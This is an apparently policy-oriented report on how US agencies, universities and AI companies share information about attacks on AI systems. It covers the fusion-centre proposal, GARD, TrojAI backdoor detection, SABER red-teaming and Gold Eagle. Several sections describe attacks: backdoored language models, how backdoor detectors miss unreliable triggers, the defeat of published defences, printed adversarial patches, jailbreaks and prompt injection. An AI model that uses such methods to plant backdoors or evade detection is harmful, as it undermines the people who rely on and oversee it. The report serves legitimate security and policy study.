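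### A proposed fusion centre

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing new information about AI threats with the government and one another, according to Axios. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a permanent body to handle the exchanges that involve classified information. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She describes the June dispute as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along.

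Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring together intelligence analysts and experts from AI companies in secure offices with classified computers. The government would tell companies how hostile groups are trying to misuse AI, so they could design safeguards against real threats. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and outputs, and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user records or trade secrets. The centre would also test models against classified information about threats, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

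Hersman wants rules to stop the government from using this information to punish the companies that supply it, and some liability protection for those that take part in good faith. Companies and agencies would govern the centre together, and it would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. She would start with biological weapons, because she expects AI models to become dangerous in that field soon and because government and industry have no established channel for it.

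That starting point limits what the centre would do for AML. It would handle jailbreaks, since anyone who wants a model's help with a forbidden weapon must first get past the model's safeguards. Hersman also wants it to check whether attackers can manipulate models and their classifiers. An air force worried about a poisoned drone detector would have less reason to use the centre.

Hersman acknowledges several obstacles. Security clearances take a long time and would go only to American citizens, so she proposes clearing a small core group, giving others one-off briefings, and issuing tear-line versions of reports. Many of the engineers who would have to build a fix could still be shut out, as Anthropic's foreign staff were in June. Companies that pass on controlled technical findings can also face civil or criminal penalties under export-control law, which Hersman thinks Congress may have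 to change. Competition authorities might object to rival companies pooling information, and she would reduce that risk by combining anonymised data inside the centre.

The promise not to punish companies would be hard to keep. Officials who learned of a dangerous jailbreak through the centre could hardly ignore it, and a rule that bound the centre might not stop the Commerce Department from acting on its own tests. After June, companies would probably want that protection written into law before reporting weaknesses in their own models.

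A new centre might also duplicate existing ones. Hersman argues that current bodies lack the necessary legal powers, classified systems and cleared staff. The AI Security Center, which she does not mention, already combines intelligence with technical testing, and its fictional case depends on a cleared company employee. Her argument is more convincing for biological threats, which fall outside the NSA's cybersecurity work. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would instead make ODNI the federal hub for information on AI risks. ODNI would work with CAISI, which IAPS considers better placed to collect reports from industry. The plan relies on existing bodies, but it would not by itself give companies a share in running the hub, which Hersman thinks is needed to keep information flowing both ways.

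Under either arrangement, Amazon's finding could have been tested on several models before the government acted, and Anthropic's engineers could have received the government's own evidence in a usable form. Someone would still have had to decide how much risk the public should accept from a model whose safeguards nobody can make perfect.

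## How do defence agencies share with universities?

University researchers usually need to publish their work to get degrees, jobs and grants. Defence agencies therefore settle most questions about sharing before the research starts, when they write the funding terms.

Three American programmes show how much those terms can vary. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Department of Defense, gave away the tools from a past programme and requires security clearances for field tests in a current one. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran the third.

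### GARD and its public tools

DARPA (2019) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. Most defences at the time protected a model against one kind of attack chosen in advance, and GARD was meant to find defences that worked against broad classes of attack. The GARD solicitation offered grants as well as contracts. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team, and Intel described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

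DARPA's *GARD* credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with four public resources:

- **Armory** is a test platform. Researchers use it to run a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario, then change the scenario and run it again.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** is the software library that Bastian demonstrated at West Point. According to DARPA (2021), it began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and GARD's researchers then worked to turn it into a standard tool.
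- **APRICOT** is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.
- **Google's self-study collection** contains "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defence, for researchers to practise on.

GARD's manager justified this openness by pointing to cryptography, which he told MeriTalk had improved by "letting people take a run at things".

By March 2024 DARPA had also given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The general tools are public, but a version adapted to a particular sensor and its test results do not have to be.

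Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, told the same event that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". He was comparing them with other defences, which performed badly for most of the programme.

### Re-testing published defences

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of whose inventors claimed some protection even against white-box attacks. Such attacks usually work by calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output, then changing the pixels in the direction that does most to mislead the model. Seven of the nine defences mainly disrupted this calculation, for example by adding random steps, and did much less to make the model harder to fool. The researchers replaced the disrupted part with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness,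 and the attacks worked again. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences relied on adversarial training.

Two years later Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 more defences from three leading conferences. By then researchers knew they should test their own defences with attacks designed to beat them, and the designers of these 13 had tried to do so. Tramèr's team still got round them all. The team had picked the defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Both this count and the earlier one are now dated, but re-tests from 2025 and 2026, including tests of defences for language models, have again found that defences which stop familiar attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

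Together the two early studies defeated 20 of 22 defences, wholly or in part, and every one of those defences had passed peer review. An air force that had installed one because it trusted the inventors' figures would have had less protection than it believed. An enemy who discovered this would have had no reason to publish it. Open publication also gave attackers better methods, but for the owners of the broken defences it mostly corrected a false belief that the defences worked as claimed.

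### TrojAI's hidden tests

Researchers in IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme tried to write software that would inspect a finished model and detect whether it contained a backdoor. An agency could use such software to check a model bought from a supplier when it cannot see how the supplier trained it. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020, and in 2022 added a second phase that covered removing backdoors as well as finding them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

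Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute led the four research teams. The teams included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston and Stony Brook universities and the University of California San Diego. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

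For each round of testing, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and released part of the collection, which the research teams used to develop their detectors. Each team then sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained file, and NIST ran it on models the team had never seen, using a machine with no network connection. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard but sent each team's detailed logs only to that team. Researchers outside the programme could also enter if their institution supplied a contact.

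NIST hid the test models to keep the test fair. A team with access to them could have examined them by hand or tuned its detector to them, but a buyer needs a detector that works automatically on an unfamiliar model.

Over the whole programme the testers produced 19,264 models. As the models grew larger, each round contained fewer of them:

| Round | Models released for practice | Models hidden for testing |
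|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 1,008 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 365 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Removing backdoors from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 |

Two approaches to detection did best. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and needed a set of similar models for comparison. **Trigger inversion** reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models.

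NIST scored detectors partly on how well they ranked models by suspicion. A score of 1.0 means the detector rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. Luck is unlikely to explain this. If half of the 12 test models had backdoors, random ratings would separate the two groups perfectly only once in 924 attempts on average.

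However, the perfect scores did not hold when the backdoors were less reliable. To enter that round, a backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute ran the same four detectors on models that responded less often, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, the median fall in score was less than 0.05, even though the triggers worked far less often than in the original test.

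An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30 per cent of the time and the attacker can show it to the model ten times, it has about a 97 per cent chance of working at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The 95 per cent threshold is also public now, so an attacker can read what the detectors were trained to find and plant a weaker backdoor.

The detectors also kept raising false alarms. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and the detectors flagged these as backdoors. The detectors were partly right, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut that nobody planted. Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues report that repairing a model can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that the model is clean. They also describe large language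 models as a "security crisis".

The programme's detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of each round, and a method that worked on images often needed extensive rebuilding before it worked on text. But combining detectors from different teams gave measurably better results than combining detectors from a single team, and the benefit would probably have been larger with more entrants. The programme's managers say that researchers around the world used the datasets, but that there was less outside involvement than they had hoped for.

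### SABER and the move to the battlefield

Public tools and hidden tests can show how an attack performs on a computer, but not whether it would stop a real vehicle on a battlefield. DARPA describes that risk as largely unknown. Its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, which opened to proposals in March 2025, is building a red team to assess it.

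DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months, with field events in months one, three, six and nine. At the first event the red team uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. The team starts without passwords or model parameters and has to obtain whatever access it needs. It may print patterns, break into computers, tamper with training data or interfere with sensors, provided the attack works through the AI and not, for example, by seizing the steering directly.

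In SABER, contractors develop the attacks and combine them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include university-affiliated research centers (UARCs) and national laboratories, carries out the attacks and writes up the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). So SABER is meant to produce procedures tested in the field, which GARD and TrojAI could not produce.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER award to BAE Systems, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another of about $4.7 million without naming the recipient. Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, with the field tests still to come. Bastian, the programme's manager, whose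 West Point briefing introduced the "hidden box", told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that planning would take four months before the first exercise. If planning began with the awards in February 2026, that exercise would run from about June 2026 until early 2027.

Universities can take part in SABER, but on very different terms from GARD's. DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that SABER is not fundamental research, so DARPA must approve any publication in advance. Anyone who attends the field events needs a Secret clearance. A project's lead investigator should be a cleared American citizen, and the lead organisation must already be able to store Secret material. Foreign professors and students can work for a subcontractor only if they are "U.S. persons",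 such as permanent residents, and they cannot work on the controlled or classified parts. DARPA expects that contractors can do much of the research between events in unclassified settings.

DARPA told applicants that the SABER programme "is not interested in defense" and that strengthening the systems under test is outside its scope, although the red team will tell their owners what it finds. DARPA also confirmed that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones are within scope. That explains much of the secrecy, since a published paper would warn the enemy. News coverage nevertheless presents SABER as a way to defend military AI.

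### The rules that keep research open

The basic American policy dates from September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers **fundamental research**, meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The government is supposed to leave those results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency is supposed to classify the work, and to make that decision before it awards the money.

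NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has put into law, the most important of which is export control. The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but they exclude information that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept national security restrictions on publication, and it never covers controlled information that a sponsor gives them. Whether they then need a licence depends on what the information is and who will receive it.

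The recipient can be in the same laboratory. Under the rule on **deemed exports**, a professor who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign student in Ohio has, in law, exported it to the student's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. The State Department has a similar rule for technical data about weapons and other military equipment. (Licences for allied governments are a separate matter.)

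President Obama created the category of **controlled unclassified information** (CUI) in 2010 to replace the various labels agencies had been using. It covers unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, including much technical information with military uses. A university that holds CUI for the Department of Defense has to keep it on computers that meet a NIST security standard. NSDD-189 had given agencies a fairly clear choice between classifying research and leaving it open. CUI gives them an option in between, which is convenient for agencies but difficult for universities with many visitors in their laboratories.

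Defence contracts often require **prepublication review**, in which the sponsor checks a paper before the researchers submit it. The research stays excluded from export controls if the sponsor only checks for its own confidential data, included by mistake, but not if the sponsor can forbid publication on security grounds. Universities therefore try to get the contracting officer to agree in writing, at the start, that the work is fundamental research.

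### How the rules apply to one attack

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students, one of them on a student visa, discover a printed pattern that hides vehicles from a detector anyone can download. An agency then asks them to test the pattern on the sensor of a drone in service.

| Step | Rule that begins to apply | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|
| The team develops the pattern with a public model and public images, on a grant with no publication limits | NSDD-189 and the export exclusion | All three can work on it and publish everything |
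| The agency asks whether it would fool the drone's sensor | The agency's duty to decide whether the new work needs classification | The team can still discuss its published paper with anyone |
| The university signs a contract that lets the agency block publication | Prepublication review; the export exclusion no longer covers the new results | The first paper stays public, but the next may not appear |
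| The agency sends specifications and sample images from the sensor | CUI and deemed-export rules | The files go on protected computers, and the foreign student may need a licence to see them |
| The team measures how often the pattern works at a test range | Classification, if the agency's guide makes such results Secret | Only people with clearances can attend or read the figures |
| The professor drafts a second paper | The agency's review of the actual text | The agency might approve a general lesson but remove the success rates and the sensor's name |

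The pattern itself may stay the same throughout, but whether the university can publish it freely depends on the information that accompanies it and the promises the university has made. A team can therefore be free to publish a dangerous finding but need permission to publish a dull one. These publication rules would probably not have applied if the team had bought a commercial drone with its own money and defeated it. The agency can withhold a test-range result even if the pattern fails.

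Universities most need to watch the third step. A carelessly worded contract could bring the students' later work on public models under the agency's review, even though that work needs nothing from the agency. The usual remedy is to split the project, keeping the open part on campus and moving the restricted part to an affiliated laboratory with cleared staff, such as a UARC. The foreign student can then finish a thesis but may never learn whether the idea works outdoors.

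Even when the work is split into open and restricted parts, a professor who does both will remember the restricted results, and no rule deals with this very well. Someone who has seen glare ruin the pattern at the range will be tempted to make glare the subject of the next open project, and a perceptive reader could guess why.

### Openness and its limits

The re-tests are the best evidence universities can offer for sharing attacks openly, since 20 defences failed because outsiders were free to attack them. Universities can also argue that defenders need to know what they face. Brian Jalaian, then at the Army Research Laboratory, told SIGNAL Media in *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning* that existing defences required knowledge of the nature and severity of an attack. An agency that keeps attacks from academics therefore cannot expect much help from them with defences. It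 also loses the help of foreign students, who make up a large share of doctoral students in American computer science departments.

Suppressing general methods would achieve little. Philip Kegelmeyer (2023), a machine-learning researcher at Sandia, told a Department of Energy conference that he could have cited six relevant papers in 2013 and 400,000 by February 2023. The second number must be a rough count, but even a small fraction of it would be too many papers for any agency to withdraw from circulation.

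The comparison with cryptography supports some openness, but it does little to justify publishing how an attack performs against a system in service. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security rests on a secret key, which users can change in seconds if it leaks. A drone's detector has no such key, and although its owner can retrain it, RAND's experiments showed that a new model trained on similar data may fall to the same attack.

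Kegelmeyer advises owners to reveal no more about a model than necessary. His example is a system that tells friendly vehicles from enemy ones. If it reports its confidence in every possible answer, an attacker can use model inversion to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Reporting only "enemy tank" makes that attack much harder, but the operator can no longer tell whether the system gave the tank, say, a 70 per cent chance, or a 40 per cent chance with a 20 per cent chance that the vehicle is a bus full of schoolchildren. Kegelmeyer also wants buyers to insist on the training data and full access to any model they are sold. A university testing a model for the government needs the same access as a buyer, but an academic paper would tend to make some of what it learned public.

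SABER strictly limits sharing. DARPA names the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command as intended recipients, and says there will be others. Academics without security clearance will have to rely on whatever papers DARPA approves.

University researchers could use even a small amount of what the exercises turn up. Kegelmeyer complains that most of the early research on evasion assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model and could change any pixel, and the SABER solicitation criticises later research on much the same grounds. If DARPA published which of those assumptions failed in the field, without naming the vehicle or giving success rates, they could stop studying attacks that no enemy could carry out. The enemy would also learn which of its own efforts to drop.

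## How do federal agencies share with one another?

Before SABER had produced any results, DARPA named several military offices that would receive them. Most findings have no such list. An Army laboratory that works out how to poison a network-intrusion detector may not know that the NSA and a civilian agency use similar detectors, or that another laboratory studied the same attack last year.

By 2020 defence and intelligence researchers had formed the Adversarial AI Working Group to deal with this problem. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) set out the group's plans. Its seven authors came from two Army research centres, an NSA cybersecurity laboratory, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Department of Defense's main AI office.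 One of them, Bastian, now manages SABER.

### A working group for researchers

The group wanted to avoid duplicating work and to tell members about relevant projects already under way. Its meetings were also meant to help members find "transition opportunities", meaning chances to hand a research result to an organisation that would put it to use. The founders chose three topics:

- **AI trusted robustness** covers the overlap between resisting attacks and the wider aims of "trustworthy AI", such as reliability, fairness and explainability.
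- **AI system security** means protecting every stage of a model's life, from data collection to deployment, when most research protected only the model.
- **Architecture vulnerabilities** are the weaknesses that come with a particular kind of machine learning.

Agencies had practical reasons to share their findings. Shipp and colleagues report that most defences that worked well for image recognition and spam filtering had limited success in defending networks, so one agency could not simply adopt another's defences. Nobody had adequately studied how to evaluate a model's security, or which defences suit which risks.

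The attacks also varied with the kind of learning. A detector that keeps learning from live network traffic can be poisoned gradually, like the firewall in the NSA's fictional story. Researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack. A model that learns by trial and error can fail for different reasons. In one simulated race, an opponent won by falling over in unusual ways, which made the other model malfunction and never finish. Checking the training data for tampering would not have prevented this.

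A small change in how a model is trained can make a published poisoning attack fail, so a single successful example is weak evidence about the risk. Shipp and colleagues wanted researchers to tamper with the same share of the training data each time and report results over many random samples, which would let laboratories compare their figures.

They did not explain how members would exchange classified results or who would keep a record of them. What became of the group is unclear. In 2022 the Department merged the JAIC, one of the bodies behind the paper, into its Chief Digital and AI Office. The JAIC had also been exploring whether shared data and models could help protect algorithms from sabotage. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon actively working to combat adversarial AI*, the JAIC's chief technology officer stopped short of saying that a strategy was being developed.

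### What CISA asks for

The working group was for researchers. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how an agency under attack can report it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a forum in which CISA works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete reports.

Much of the long checklist would apply to any computer break-in: internet addresses, file fingerprints, times, victims and the attacker's identity if known. For AI systems, CISA also asks for the model's name, version, task and architecture, what is known about its training data, and any outside systems it could reach. For an attack on a language model, it asks for the hostile prompt and enough of the response to show that the attack worked. It also asks reporters to cite ATLAS techniques where they can and to describe the procedure the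 attacker used. A complete report would therefore cover the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures.

A report then moves through these steps:

1. CISA sorts it by urgency.
2. Analysts check it, combine it with other reports, add what they know and remove identifying details.
3. They decide what to do, such as warning victims, passing on ways to detect the attack, or publishing an alert.
4. CISA shares the result with other federal agencies, state and local governments, industry or foreign partners, as far as the Traffic Light Protocol label allows.

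Anyone who has a method for exploiting a flaw that is not yet public should send it through a separate vulnerability form, because it is more sensitive.

CISA's checklist works best when the attack involves ordinary software. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public store of Python software, giving it the same name as a component needed by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. For several days, people who installed those versions on Linux could receive the attacker's package, which copied files and settings from their computers. A victim could fill in most of the checklist: the package's fingerprint, the address that received the stolen data, the dates, the affected versions, and the remedy, which was to remove the package. Another agency could then search its own computers for the same file within minutes.

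A report on a printed pattern that hides vehicles would leave most of those fields empty. The form has no field for how often an attack works, or for the height, lighting and angle of the test. Another agency would need those details to judge whether its own detector was at risk.

CISA also excludes from the playbook "AI safety", by which it means risks to life, health, property or the environment. The NSA's threats exchange covers accidents as well as attacks. An operator whose detector has failed for no obvious reason could raise the failure in the exchange straight away, but would need some grounds for suspecting an attack before reporting it under the playbook.

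CISA promised periodic updates in the playbook's fact sheet, dated 14 January 2025, six days before President Trump took office. The agency has since shrunk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the President "hollowed out the agency", ended an important mechanism for collaboration and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. It is unclear how many reports about AI the playbook has produced.

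### Testing models together

Agencies can also learn about weaknesses by testing models jointly. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, including the NSA, CISA and several national laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health. Each could supply expertise the institute lacked, for example on nuclear security or biological weapons.

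TRAINS focused mostly on what a capable model might help someone do, such as design a weapon or break into a network. This overlaps with AML because testers often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a method that works for them will work for an attacker too. The government has said little publicly about the results, and it is unclear whether the taskforce still meets.

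CAISI's position became less certain in 2026. Officials told it to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on its June order on AI, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. The order then left CAISI out. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, said people would ask whether its role was "being reduced or simply redefined". "Redefined" seems more accurate, because the order requires officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, and CAISI was testing Anthropic's safeguards later that month.

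The order gives the NSA the lead in judging which models have advanced hacking abilities. Under the Federal Register text, developers may give the government access to such a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the President ruled out using that part of the order to create a licensing requirement. Coverage depends on how good a model is at attacking computers, so a model that is easy to deceive but poor at hacking would not qualify.

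The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed a body more focused on AI security, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already pool warnings through such centres. The new one was meant to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Neither the June 2026 order nor the White House statement launching Gold Eagle mentions it, and it is unclear whether the department ever set it up.

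### Gold Eagle

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. He told the Treasury Secretary to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The Treasury is an odd choice for a cybersecurity body, although large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose ability to find flaws alarmed officials.

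When the clearinghouse launched in July, the administration had not specified which agency would oversee its daily operations, according to SC Media. The Record reported in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that it was housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, later said the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon managed it. The White House would not name the companies taking part, Gold reported for CNN in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

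Gold Eagle relies on an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and CISA uses it to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Accounts differ on whether a report goes first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. The law firm Steptoe says anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and Gold Eagle then assesses it. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, says Gold Eagle screens reports, and those that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE. The two accounts may describe the same process from different starting points, since GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE.

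Suppose a bank and a Navy contractor each use an AI model to search the same open-source program, and both models find the same error. The process would run roughly like this:

1. Both send reports, and software recognises them as duplicates.
2. Automated tools check that the flaw is real and rank it by urgency.
3. Staff at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has decades of experience in this work, open a single case and contact the program's maintainers.
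4. Government and industry engineers may help to write the patch.
5. Agencies and infrastructure operators learn that the patch exists and how soon they need it.

The government can contribute most to the ranking. It may know from intelligence which programs foreign hackers are trying to break into, and can rank those first without explaining why. Sharing the flaws was harder, and at the launch a White House official told The Record that administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. The official also said the effort depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was then due to expire in September.

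Outside specialists question how much this will achieve. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts, and that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked. She thought a more "realistic win" would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. The Adversarial AI Working Group had likewise wanted to prevent duplicated research. Alex Stamos, a security executive, would rather CISA got its staff back, since Congress originally gave CISA the task.

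Moussouris also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. In November 2026, hackers gained access to some systems at a Treasury bureau that handles reports of suspicious financial transactions, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Nothing suggests that they reached Gold Eagle, and VINCE is not a Treasury system. But the breach may still make companies less willing to trust a clearinghouse led by the Treasury.

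### Would Gold Eagle accept an attack on a model?

The June order deals with using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. News reports call Gold Eagle an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which could be misread to mean that it collects attacks on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", which is also a means of attack rather than a target.

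Neither the order nor the launch statement from the White House (2026) specifies whether Gold Eagle accepts weaknesses in AI models. The law that CISA works under may cover some of them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that a "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a security control. A coding error in PyTorch clearly qualifies. A prompt injection that gets a government chatbot to reveal protected files probably does too, because it defeats the control protecting them.

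The printed pattern is harder to fit into the definition. If the detector guards the fence of an air base, it is arguably a security control, and the pattern defeats it. If the detector is on a drone that looks for enemy vehicles, it has the same weakness but doesn't control access to anything, so the definition seems not to apply.

Even if CISA interpreted the definition broadly, Gold Eagle's process would be poorly suited to such reports. Two different patterns that fool the same detector could reflect one weakness or two, so duplicates would be harder to identify than when two reports describe the same faulty line of code. Staff would also need to test a pattern repeatedly, perhaps with the sensor itself, to confirm that it works, and there would often be no single patch to distribute.

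Gold Eagle might still be useful in an emergency because it may put agencies in contact with developers of open-source AI models. The National Cyber Director said at the launch that such developers were among the participants, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. If so, an agency that found a backdoor in one of their models could use those contacts to reach the developer, whatever the formal rules on reports.

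### What Congress has ordered

Congress has addressed attacks on AI models more directly, through the annual defence authorisation acts. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Many of them are meant to speed up adoption, and three deal with security.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) requires the Department of Defense to write a single policy on AI security, in consultation with other relevant agencies. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaks among the threats that the policy must address. The Department must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring its AI systems. The 180-day deadline passed on 16 June 2026, and a report on threats and protective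 measures was due by 31 August, according to AGORA's database summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. It is unclear whether the Department met either deadline.

Section 1513 calls for a risk-based security framework for the AI that the Department buys. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists adversarial tampering, data theft and supply chain weaknesses among the risks the framework covers. The resulting standards will become requirements in relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. That could make section 1513 the most effective of the three, because suppliers can ignore guidance with little risk but may not get paid if they breach a contract.

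Under section 6601, the NSA's AI Security Center must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Lawfare notes that the previous year's act had already given the centre a legal basis.

All three provisions lead to policies, standards or guidance. As these summaries describe them, none requires an agency that discovers a new attack to tell another agency. The Department could write such a requirement into its section 1512 policy, but it would bind only the Department's own components.

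Congress had not finished the act for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House and Senate each had a version, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress returned from the elections with little time to agree on a joint text. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a national register of test facilities, including those of universities and companies, for use by the armed services and their partners. It would also set up regional test centres. Neither proposal is specific to AI, but the register would help an agency find a place to test a printed pattern outdoors.

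### Who receives what

The table compares these arrangements, with the NSA's AI Security Center included because it handles the most closely related material.

| Body or rule | Legal basis | What it receives | Who sees it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial AI Working Group | None stated; researchers formed it themselves | Research problems and results | Defence and intelligence researchers | Unclear since 2020 |
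| CISA playbook | Voluntary guidance | Attacks, attempted attacks and vulnerabilities involving AI | CISA, then whoever the sender's label allows | Published January 2025; amount of use unclear |
| TRAINS | No statute of its own; CAISI's predecessor set it up | Results of joint tests on advanced models | Member agencies | Unclear |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | A recommendation in the AI Action Plan | Warnings of threats to AI security | Infrastructure operators and agencies | Proposed; unclear whether it exists |
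| Gold Eagle | Executive Order 14409 | Software flaws, especially those AI has found | Its managers and the CERT Coordination Center, then vendors and users | Operating since July 2026 |
| AI Security Center | Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Intelligence and partners' reports on threats to AI | NSA staff and selected partners | Operating under a new name |
| Sections 1512 and 1513 | Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | No reports; they require policy and contract standards | Defence officials and suppliers | In force; progress unclear |

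The arrangements overlap most on flaws in the software that runs models. Someone who finds such a flaw could reasonably report it to CISA under the playbook, to Gold Eagle, or to the AI Security Center if a defence contractor uses the software. If several of these bodies receive reports, they may not realise that the reports describe the same flaw. Gold Eagle can remove duplicates only from the reports it receives.

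Attacks on what a model has learned are less well covered. The AI Security Center accepts reports of them, but its job is to protect national security systems and defence suppliers. A civilian agency that uses drones to map wildfires may depend on a similar detector to the Air Force's and yet have no regular place in the centre's exchange. It could report a suspected attack to CISA, but CISA's form was not designed for such attacks. The NSA would face a further obstacle in warning the agency, because what it knows about an attack will often be classified, and somebody would have to write a tear-line version for an agency outside the exchange.

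Authority to order a fix is divided as well. In the June order, the President gave separate instructions for national security systems, the Department of Defense's own systems and civilian ones. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies but not to the armed forces. Its current deadlines start at three days for high-risk flaws, according to SC Media. If a civilian agency and a military unit used the same vulnerable model, the agency might have to disconnect it within three days while the unit kept using it.

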